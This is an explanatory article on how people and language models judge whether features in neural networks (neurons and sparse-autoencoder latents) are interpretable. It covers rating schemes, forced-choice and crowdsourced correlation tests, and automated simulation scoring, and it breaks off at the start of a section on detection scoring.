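# Human and Automated Measures of Feature Interpretability: What Each Captures and When They Disagree

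## Features, explanations and what "interpretable" can mean

Feature interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a feature, one small part of what goes on inside a neural network. The concept is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what each part of a trained network does. Some researchers measure it by asking people to rate a feature, describe it, or guess when it will activate. Others use language models to write a short description of the feature and then test that description. The two approaches can give different results, partly because "interpretable" has more than one meaning.

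### Neurons and activations

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. To do this, it passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which turns it into long lists of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and watch what changes. But they lack an account of what the numbers stand for.

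The obvious way to explain a neuron is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what they share, but often they share nothing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in a vision model fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

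One likely cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few features are active at once. Bricken and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise even without superposition. They imagine a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the network's cross-entropy loss (its average prediction error) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires in two contexts, even though that neuron is harder to understand.

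### Sparse autoencoders and the problem of scale

If each feature has its own combination of neurons, the thing to look for is a direction in the network's activations: a recipe such as "a lot of neuron 12, a little of neuron 300, a negative amount of neuron 41". "Feature" has become the general word for a neuron or a direction that researchers treat as standing for one thing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites the model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary, and then tries to rebuild the original from those entries. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

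$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token, and $f(x)$ is a longer list with one number for each dictionary entry, or latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_d$ holds the direction of one latent. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the total size of $f(x)$ that keeps most latents at zero. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few latents for each token.

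Latents are often far easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents, one of which fires on Arabic script. When they searched for neurons with Arabic text among their top 20 examples, they found only one, and only one of its 20 examples contained Arabic.

The latents an SAE finds depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, though, so they are not a definitive list of what a network represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller SAE had missed. They also trained SAEs on the latents and could often break a latent into further interpretable parts.

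Researchers have mostly chosen larger dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of SAEs, covers every layer of seven Qwen language models with dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 latents per layer. The 8-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, so its SAEs have about 2.4 million latents in each of two versions.

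People cannot score millions of features by hand. In 2023 one annotator at Anthropic scored 162 features and neurons, each at several strengths of activation, and his colleagues called the method "labor intensive". Even at five minutes per latent, a million latents would take one person about 40 working years. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a language model could write explanations for a million latents for $200. An explanation here is a short text that states what makes a feature respond. The explainer is the model that writes it, and the scorer is a model that scores it by using it to predict activations.

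### Four questions about one feature

Calling a feature interpretable can mean that there is a pattern in what activates it, that someone can put that pattern into words, that a particular explanation states the pattern correctly, or that knowing the explanation helps someone predict or change what the model does.

A diagram in Paulo and Belrose (2026), *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, illustrates the differences with a latent that fires on phrases such as "2000 kg of steel", "10 tons of wheat", "60 mg" and "10 days since". Readers can easily tell that "the dog was walking in" does not belong with these phrases. The pattern is also easy to describe, and the diagram's label for it is "units of measurement".

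If an explainer saw only the steel, wheat and milligram examples, it might reasonably write "weights", which is too narrow because it misses "10 days since". The latent is still as regular and as easy to name as before, so a low score for this explanation would mostly reflect which examples the explainer saw. "Units of measurement" could be too broad. If the latent fires on a unit only when a number comes before it, the sentence "a kilogram is a unit of mass" fits the explanation but doesn't activate the latent.

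Even a perfect explanation of what activates the latent may not tell anyone how to change the model. Turning up the units latent might make the model fill its text with quantities, or it might change nothing because the later layers don't use the latent. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the difference between a concept that a network encodes and one that it uses, and introduces a test for it. If a neuron's explanation is "years", for example, the test can use a prompt that asks for the year after a given year. The model runs on one year, but the neuron is given the activation it has for a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match.

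They applied the test to GPT-2 XL neurons chosen from those whose GPT-4-written explanations scored best, and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations implied. The test covered only single neurons, and any one neuron may have little effect if the network spreads a concept over many. But the result does show that a good score does not guarantee that a neuron has the causal role its explanation implies.

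For some features, the answer to all four questions is yes. In the model Bricken and colleagues studied, Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate their Arabic latent, and 98 percent of those that activate it strongly. When they set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They acknowledge that they chose this latent partly because it was easy to test.

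### Features that make sense by their effects

Sometimes the texts that activate a feature are hard to describe, while its effect on the model's output is obvious. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature, a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It has no simple description in terms of the preceding text, and an explanation based on that text scored 0.6 on a test where guessing scores about 0.5. A feature that is better described by its effect on what the model outputs next than by the text that activates it is called output-centric.

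Many features can be described both by the inputs that activate them and by their effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition and pushes the model towards the concept of war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they point to "trade war" and "bidding war".

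Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature's effect on the output in one of two ways. They either multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's internal state into token scores, which shows the tokens it promotes, or turn the feature up and record which tokens gain most. In their tests, descriptions written from activating texts were better at identifying what triggers a feature, and output-centric ones were better at identifying its effect, often by wide margins. Combinations of the two generally did best. A description's score on one test is therefore weak evidence about its score on the other, so *From Input to Output* (2026) keeps separate input-side and output-side interpretations for each feature.

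### Two definitions of "interpretable"

Most automated work assumes that a feature is interpretable if a short explanation can capture it. Huang and colleagues take such an explanation to mean that the neuron fires on all the strings that fit it and on no others. *Position* (2025), a paper on uses for SAEs, gives a related definition, in which a feature is interpretable if its values indicate whether a single concept is present. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use a more fixed vocabulary, measuring how well the latents of vision models match concepts that people have already labelled in images.

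Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that meaning has to fit into a few words. They consider a latent interpretable "if a human can distinguish activating from non-activating examples", and their method uses no written explanation at any stage. Their main test is intruder detection, in which the judge looks for the one passage in a group that does not activate the latent. One of their arguments is that writing explanations adds many decisions unrelated to the latent, such as how many examples to show the explainer, how to mark the active tokens and how long the answer should be, and each can change the score. Paulo was also the lead author of the explanation pipeline described above.

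Natural-language explanations can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues give the example of "years between 2000 and 2003", which needs clarification because it could include or exclude 2003.

However, what a person shows by telling examples apart depends on the examples. If the passage that does not belong is about a dog, someone who has noticed only that the others contain numbers will pick it out, even if the latent responds to something much narrower. Written explanations are also easier to share than a person's ability to recognize a pattern, and a researcher who wants to find the latents for medical doses among two million needs text to search. Finally, a test that uses only activating passages can miss an output-centric feature, even though a short explanation such as "promotes words about reputation" describes it well.

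The definitions mostly concern different questions. Telling examples apart tests whether there is a pattern. An explanation's score depends on whether there is a pattern and on whether that particular explanation is correct and well worded, so a low score does not show which of these failed.

### The statistics

Suppose 20 of 100 passages activate the units latent. A scorer reads the explanation and marks 25 passages as activating, 15 of them correctly. The table's examples for precision, recall and balanced accuracy use these numbers. Its examples for the two correlations use four tokens with real activations of 1, 2, 3 and 10, for which the scorer predicted 1, 2, 3 and 4.

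| Statistic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the passages the scorer marks, the share that activate the feature | 15 of 25, or 0.60 |
| Recall | Of the passages that activate the feature, the share the scorer marks | 15 of 20, or 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of the scorer's success rates on activating and on non-activating passages | Average of 15/20 and 70/80, or 0.81 |
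| Pearson correlation | How closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | 0.89 |
| Spearman correlation | The same calculation on ranks, so that only the order counts | 1.00, since the order is the same |
| Chance level | The score that guessing would earn | 20 percent for finding one odd passage among five |

Balanced accuracy is useful because features are rarely active. A scorer that answered "no" to all 100 passages would be right 80 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, which is chance level. Precision falls when an explanation is too broad, and recall falls when it is too narrow. In Huang and colleagues' sample of highly scored GPT-4 explanations, precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50.

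The choice of statistic can change how strong a result looks. *C2R* (2026), a paper on SAE training, reports that GPT-5-mini, used as a stand-in for human judges, matched them 97.3 percent of the time, with a Pearson correlation of 0.74. A gap like this can appear when nearly all the answers are "no". If a person and a model each say "yes" to 5 passages in 100 and share 4 of those, they agree on 98 percent of passages, but the correlation between their answers is only 0.79.

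Percentages also mean little without the chance level. Bricken and colleagues asked a language model whether a feature should make a given token more likely, and the right answer was "yes" half the time. The model averaged 74 percent for latents and 58 percent for neurons, which is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In Paulo and Belrose's study, people averaged 64 percent at finding the odd passage among five, more than three times the 20 percent expected from guessing.

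A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under conditions that should not matter, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. When Paulo and Belrose had two people take the same test on 40 latents, their scores correlated at 0.87, which is evidence of reliability, though from only three to five trials per latent. They treat human judgement as the gold standard for validity and accept a language model as a judge only to the extent that its scores track people's. This standard makes sense for testing whether people can see a pattern. It is weaker for testing whether a feature can be used to control the model, because two people who read the same activating passages can agree completely without having seen what the feature does to the model's output.

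## How people judge a feature

People can learn different things about a feature depending on what they see and what they are asked. Researchers have mostly used one of four designs. A person can look at the inputs that activate a feature and rate how much sense those inputs make, or guess which of two inputs activates it more. They can read a finished explanation and mark the inputs that fit it. Or they can use their understanding of the feature in a task, such as deciding which features to delete from a model. The judges range from the researchers themselves to anonymous workers who earn about a third of a cent per answer.

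### Ratings

Anthropic's annotator in 2023 used a rubric worth up to 14 points. He looked at the texts on which a feature fired and the tokens it made the model more likely to produce, then tried to explain the feature. If he couldn't, it scored 0. Otherwise, he gave points for his confidence in the explanation, how consistently the texts fitted it, whether the promoted tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

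Few other rating schemes score a feature's effect on the output, but adding all the points into one total hides where they came from. An output-centric latent, such as the one that promotes words about reputation, would lose most of the points for activating texts. It could end up with the same total as a latent whose texts follow an obvious pattern but whose promoted tokens look random. The annotator, one of the paper's authors, also graded his own explanations. Nothing in the procedure would have caught a specific but wrong explanation that he was confident in.

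*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used ratings to compare gated SAEs with standard ones. The training penalty that keeps most latents at zero also makes a standard SAE underestimate how strongly the remaining ones fire. A gated SAE decides which latents are on separately from how strong they are, and the penalty applies only to the first decision. It needed about half as many active latents to reconstruct the model's activations equally well.

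Better reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE's latents make more sense to people, so one study had expert raters compare two kinds of SAE. They judged 150 latents from one language model and 192 from another. The study was double-blind, so nobody knew during the rating which kind of SAE a latent came from. For each latent, the rater looked for an explanation, paying most attention to the strongest examples, and then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. Raters found the two kinds about equally interpretable, and the study could not establish whether one was better. A study of this size could have detected only a large difference. If half of the 342 latents came from each kind of SAE and raters said "yes" to about 60 percent of them, chance alone could produce a gap of 10 percentage points.

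Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used crowd workers instead of experts. They were looking for the parts of a small language model that produce particular behaviours, such as choosing "is" after "the teacher" and "are" after "the teachers". To find them, they estimated how much the model's preference for "is" after "the teacher" would change if a latent had the activation it has for "the teachers". The latents with the largest effects made up the circuit for that behaviour.

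Workers rated latents on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8, and latents from one task's circuit averaged 81.5. They also rated latents as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

The latents a model relies on may not always be the ones people understand best. The researchers chose tasks involving things people already have words for, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and a circuit for a behaviour that nobody has a name for might score much lower. The scale is also hard to interpret. An average of 52.8 could mean that about half of the latents are clear and the rest are meaningless, or that nearly all of them are a bit vague, and one worker's 80 may be another's 60. Ratings like these work best for comparing groups of features that the same people judged in the same way.

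A more basic weakness of ratings is that there is no right answer to check them against. People are good at finding patterns, even in lists of unrelated texts, and a rater who finds one that isn't there will still give a high score.

### Choosing between two images

A forced-choice task has a right answer. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit (their term for a neuron or channel in a vision model) and nine that activate it least. They also showed two new images, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly, and asked people to pick the strong one and rate their confidence on a three-point scale. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Paulo and Belrose use a similar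 task for language models, called intruder detection, with passages of text.

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker had to pass at least five practice trials and then did 40 real ones, with five obvious questions mixed in to catch inattentive workers. Workers got no instructions to look for particular properties, such as colour or shape. At least 63 workers per model passed the checks, which gave 30 judges for each unit.

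Altogether the study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine models. About 76,000 passed all the quality checks. The researchers rejected the other 57,310, including 10,570 rejected only because the worker had taken part before.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether larger models are easier to understand. This seemed plausible because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and larger models have more units, so they don't have to pack as many features into each one. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images.

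Neither kind of scale made units more interpretable. With real photographs as the reference images, people scored about 80 percent on every model, and few of the differences between models were statistically significant. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old at the time. The models' accuracy at classifying images varied from about 60 to 85 percent, but more accurate models did not have more interpretable units.

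A score of 80 percent overstates how often a person knows the answer. Someone who knows it 60 percent of the time and guesses between two options the rest of the time will score 80 percent on average.

The researchers also tried replacing the reference photographs with synthetic images, which a program adjusts step by step until they activate the unit as strongly as possible. For every model, the synthetic images helped people less than the photographs did.

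Their most important result is that scores fell when the test was made slightly harder. In the main experiment, the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. The researchers repeated the test with less extreme images for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on 400 million images. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, where an image still activates the unit more than 99 percent of the collection does. With synthetic reference images, scores at this level dropped almost to the level of guessing. Scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to judge in the first test did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones.

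The harder test may be unfair if a unit responds to one thing when strongly active and to something else when moderately active, because the reference images would then illustrate the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single smooth hump with no separate peak at high activations, which they take as evidence that the unit responds to the same thing at both levels. But a smooth distribution can still have several causes, as the neuron that fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests suggests. Either way, people in the first test had learned to recognize what the unit does at its extremes, and most of its activity falls outside them.

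The study tests only single units, so it can't detect whether a network that spreads its features over many units has become easier to understand. As with intruder detection, a correct answer also doesn't show how precisely the person understood the pattern.

### Checking an explanation against inputs

When researchers already have an explanation, they can ask people whether it is correct. For years they usually did this by showing crowd workers the explanation and the images that activate a neuron most strongly, then asking whether the two match. The explanation's score was the share of images that matched. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), by Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng, traces this method back to 2015, calls it perhaps the most common one, and points out that it measures only recall.

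Suppose a neuron fires on all 100 photographs of Dalmatians in a set of 10,000 and on nothing else. In the same set, 800 photographs show dogs of any kind and 3,000 show animals. A worker who sees only the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly sees only Dalmatians, so the explanations "Dalmatians", "dogs" and "animals" fit equally well.

| Explanation | Photographs that fit it | Recall | Precision | Correlation with the neuron |
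|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dalmatians" | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "dogs" | 800 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| "animals" | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The workers would need to see poodles and horses that don't activate the neuron to notice that "dogs" and "animals" are too broad. An explanation that is too narrow can also pass. If the neuron fires strongly on Dalmatians and weakly on leopards and ladybirds, the images that activate it most would all be Dalmatians, and "Dalmatians" would get full marks even though the neuron responds to spots.

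An older alternative avoids this problem by using images in which people have already labelled every concept. Researchers divide the number of images that have both the concept and a high activation by the number that have either. This score, called intersection over union, would be 100/800, or 0.13, for "dogs" in the example. It catches explanations that are too broad, but it can only test concepts that somebody has already labelled.

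Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, set out to measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept over all images, with people supplying the labels. A revised version appeared the following year as *Beyond Top Activations* (2026). The score is the Pearson correlation, which they write as an average over $N$ images:

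$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, and $\bar{c}_i$ is the label for that image, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The bars mean that both have been rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The activations cost almost nothing to compute, but having three workers label 50,000 images would cost about $600 for one explanation, or $600,000 for a study of 1,000 explanations.

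#### Choosing which images to label

Labeling a random sample of images saves money, but most concepts are too rare for this to work well. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images has an 84 percent chance of not containing it, and then no correlation can be computed.

Oikarinen and colleagues solve this with importance sampling. They favor the images that matter most to the answer, then correct for this bias. An image matters a lot if its term $\bar{a}_i\bar{c}_i$ is far from zero, which mostly happens when the neuron fires strongly and the concept is present. The best sampling scheme would pick each image with a probability proportional to the size of this term.

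That requires the labels, which don't exist yet, so they use estimates from SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The estimates only affect which images people see. In the 2026 version, 80 percent of the sampling follows the estimates and 20 percent is random, so an image with a wrong estimate can still appear.

The correction is a weight. If an image was ten times more likely to be picked than it would have been at random, it counts for a tenth as much:

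$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

Here $S$ is the sample of $n$ images, $p$ is the probability of picking an image at random, and $q$ is the probability of picking it under the new scheme. Since a fifth of the sampling is random, $q$ is at least a fifth of $p$, so no image can count for more than five times its normal weight. Without that limit, a single unexpected image could greatly change the estimate.

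Bad guesses from SigLIP make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. In the 2025 version, this approach needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. In the 2026 version, it needed about 13 times fewer.

#### Dealing with wrong answers

Crowd workers also make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine workers label each of 300 images per neuron. Compared with ImageNet's labels, the workers were wrong 13 percent of the time. When the test was repeated for the 2026 version with ten neurons and 600 images each, the error rate was about 23 percent.

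Some of these errors may come from wrong labels in ImageNet or from ambiguous images. But the pay doesn't encourage careful work. Workers get five cents for a task of 15 images, which takes about 15 seconds. Three of the researchers also labelled a sample of the same images, and they agreed with one another far more than the workers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers scored 0.77 and the workers 0.40.

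Errors at this rate distort scores most when a concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain the concept, and one worker with a 13 percent error rate labels them all. The worker will mark 87 of the 100 but also wrongly mark 1,287 of the other 9,900. A neuron that fires on exactly the right 100 images, with a perfect explanation, would then have a correlation of only about 0.21 with the worker's labels. At an error rate of 23 percent, the correlation would be about 0.13.

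Asking several workers about each image helps, and the question is how to combine their answers. The simplest options are to average them or take a majority vote. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead, which starts from how likely the concept was before anyone answered. If every worker has the same error rate $\eta$, and $y$ of them say "yes" and $n$ say "no", then

$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

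where $\beta$ is the starting probability. With an error rate of 13 percent, each extra "yes" multiplies the odds by about 6.7. If the concept has a starting probability of 1 percent and two workers both say "yes", the probability that it is really there is still only 31 percent. A majority vote would have counted it as certain.

The starting probability can be the same for every image, or SigLIP can estimate it for each image. If SigLIP estimates 50 percent for an image, two "yes" answers raise the probability to 98 percent. In the 2025 tests, using SigLIP's estimates cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy to about a fifth. With the same starting probability for every image, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote. So most of the saving came from SigLIP's estimates rather than from a better way of combining people's answers.

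This makes the final score partly a machine's judgement. In the sampling step, the weights cancel out any bias in SigLIP's estimates, but nothing does so here. Using SigLIP here could also favour some explanations over others. One method in the study, Linear Explanations, had used SigLIP's labels to write its explanations. In the 2025 results for a vision transformer, its average correlation was 0.15 when every image had the same starting probability and 0.24 when SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities, the largest increase of any method. It came first either way, but its lead was smaller when the starting probabilities were equal.

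#### What the studies cost and found

Both versions compared five ways of writing explanations on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, for a total of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. The workers saw an explanation and 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd error rate | 13% | about 23% |
| Images per explanation | 90 | 180 |
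| Workers per image | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of the study | $720 | $2,160 |
| Estimated cost without the new methods | $108,000 | about $90,000 |
| Expected error in a correlation, using SigLIP's guesses | about 12% | about 20% |

The $108,000 is an estimate of what the same accuracy would have cost with random sampling and simpler ways of combining answers, calculated by multiplying the $720 by savings factors of 30 and 5. The later version is a better guide to what such a study costs. It cost three times as much and still had a larger expected error, because the workers were less accurate than the first test had suggested.

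With an expected error of 20 percent, an explanation whose true correlation is 0.20 would typically score around 0.16 or 0.24. That is too imprecise to rank two similar explanations of one neuron, but averages over 100 neurons vary much less. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their forced-choice test on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, or $3.60 per unit, compared with $2.16 per explanation here.

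Linear Explanations got the highest scores, even though this study allowed it only one concept per neuron and the method can describe a neuron as a weighted mixture such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Two recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because both focus on the images that activate a neuron most strongly and write descriptions too specific to cover images that activate it more weakly. Raters who saw only the most strongly activating images would probably have scored these descriptions higher.

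Even the best method averaged only about 0.2. Workers' mistakes account for part of this, but the neuron's behavior also limits the score. Labels are only "yes" or "no", so they can't capture differences in strength. If a neuron responds only to Dalmatians but fires at 10 for half of them and at 2 for the other half, even perfect labels give a correlation of 0.83. If a neuron responds equally to two unrelated and equally rare things, an explanation that names only one of them can't score above about 0.7. A low score might therefore mean that the explanation is bad, that the neuron is polysemantic or that the workers were careless.

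The researchers also note that crowd workers may favour simple explanations because they lack the knowledge to judge more technical ones. The procedure covers only what activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the output.

### Tests of use

Another test is whether a person understands a set of features well enough to change what a model does. Marks and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method they call SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Nothing in the data showed which difference the classifier was supposed to learn, and it mostly learned gender. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9 percent of the time and their gender 87.4 percent of the time.

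The researchers then found the latents that most influenced the classifier, read through them, and judged whether each was relevant to the task. They set the ones that seemed to be about gender to zero. They made these judgments themselves rather than using crowdworkers. The method doesn't need biographies of male nurses or female professors.

| | Profession correct | Answers that match gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
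|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession that the classifier performs worst on. After the latents were removed and the classifier was retrained, it did almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

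Two comparisons suggest that the human judgements mattered. When the researchers removed latents picked by their measured effect on gender, which required balanced data that SHIFT does not use, worst-group accuracy was 62.9 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for the latents they had picked by reading. When they removed neurons picked by measured effect, it was 41.5 percent.

This is stronger evidence than a rating, because a wrong judgement can make the classifier worse. But it tests many judgements at once, so one misunderstood latent could go unnoticed. It also doesn't require a full explanation. A person who thinks a latent responds to the word "she" and a person who thinks it responds to anything about women would both delete it, with the same result. The judges also knew the model, the data and the purpose of the exercise, so it's unclear whether anyone else would have made the same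 choices.

Studies in which people use individual features still seem to be rare. The 2026 version of the crowdsourcing study includes a related test, with a program in place of the person. For each category in a new set of images, the program picks the neuron whose explanation is closest in meaning to the category's name, then checks how well that neuron's activation separates images in the category from the rest. Linear Explanations came first or tied for first on all three sets of images. On a set with ten everyday categories, such as cats and trucks, the neurons picked using its explanations ranked an image from the right category above an image from another category 79 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one of the methods based on language models and 50 percent for guessing. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as they did on the crowd workers' labels, which is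 some evidence that explanations with higher correlations are also more useful for finding a neuron.

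## How language models write and score explanations

Paying crowd workers to check explanations for millions of latents would be too expensive, and people would still have to write the explanations. Automated methods use language models for both tasks. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Later methods follow the same approach and differ mainly in what the scorer has to predict and which examples it gets.

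### From activations to an explanation

The first step is to run the model on a large body of text and record when each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, split into sequences of 256. The choice of text determines which features can get an explanation. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the latents never fired on this text. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 percent never fired.

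The explainer can read only a small sample of the passages that activate a feature. Bills and colleagues took their examples from the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most strongly. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens each and compared ways of choosing them. On average, explanations scored higher when the passages came from the whole range of activations than when they came only from the strongest.

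When a language model sees only the passages that activate a latent most strongly, its explanation tends to be too narrow. For one latent, those passages led to "the concept of a buffer", which scored 0.74 on detection. A sample from the whole activation range showed that the latent also fires on cushions, zones and the television character Buffy, and the explanation that mentioned them scored 0.93. The narrow explanation would have looked fine if the test had also used only the strongest passages. But weak activations can hide a pattern. For a latent that fires on descriptions of food and leftovers, the strongest passages led to an explanation that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, close to guessing.

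In the prompt, markers surround the tokens that activated the feature, and a list after each passage gives how strongly each one did so. The explainer's task is to describe briefly what the passages have in common. One example in the prompt gives the explanation "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment" for "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Having the explainer reason step by step first took much longer and did not significantly improve the scores. Because the passages are so short, the method will probably miss a pattern that spans several paragraphs.

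The scorer then works on passages that the explainer hasn't seen. Otherwise, an explanation could earn a high score just by listing its examples.

### Simulation scoring

In simulation scoring, the method Bills and colleagues used, the scorer reads the explanation and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token in a text. If $s_t$ is the prediction for token $t$ and $a_t$ is the real activation, the score is the Pearson correlation between them:

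$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The predictions need to rise and fall with the activations, but they don't need to match their size. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a feature that GPT-4 explained as responding to the dollar sign. On the text "for just £5.99 €6.99 $9.99", the feature's activation was 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign and 0 on everything else. A scorer that follows the explanation and predicts activation only on the dollar sign gets a correlation of 0.55. A scorer given the explanation "currency symbols" would get 0.98.

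A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predictions are good enough to stand in for the neuron inside the model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in class notes titled *Automated Interpretability*, describe how Bills and colleagues tested this. They replaced the neuron's activations with the scorer's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed. They then compared this with the change $D_{\text{mean}}$ that results from replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

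$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than the average. This test takes much more compute than a correlation. Bills and colleagues found that the correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly used that.

Most of their explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The researchers could raise scores by having GPT-4 suggest counterexamples and then revise the explanation based on the neuron's responses.

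#### Strong and random fragments

A neuron that rarely fires is inactive in most random text, which leaves almost no activations to correlate. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a score based on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. The LessWrong post used five 64-token fragments of each kind to compare ordinary neurons with features from a method very similar to an SAE.

In one part of the small model Pythia-70M, the mixed score was no higher for the learned features than for single positions in the model's activations. But the learned features did better on both kinds of fragment when each was scored separately. Some of the single positions stayed highly active throughout a fragment, for instance in text made up largely of numbers. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" let the scorer tell such a fragment from a random one, but did not help it predict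 which tokens within the fragment had higher activations.

Suppose the activations are 7, 9, 7 and 9 on the tokens of a strongly activating fragment and 0, 2, 0 and 2 on those of a random one. If the scorer predicts 8 for every token in the first fragment and 1 for every token in the second, the correlation over all eight tokens is 0.96. Yet the predictions capture none of the variation within either fragment. Scoring the fragments separately would reveal this.

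### Detection scoring and the word "stop"

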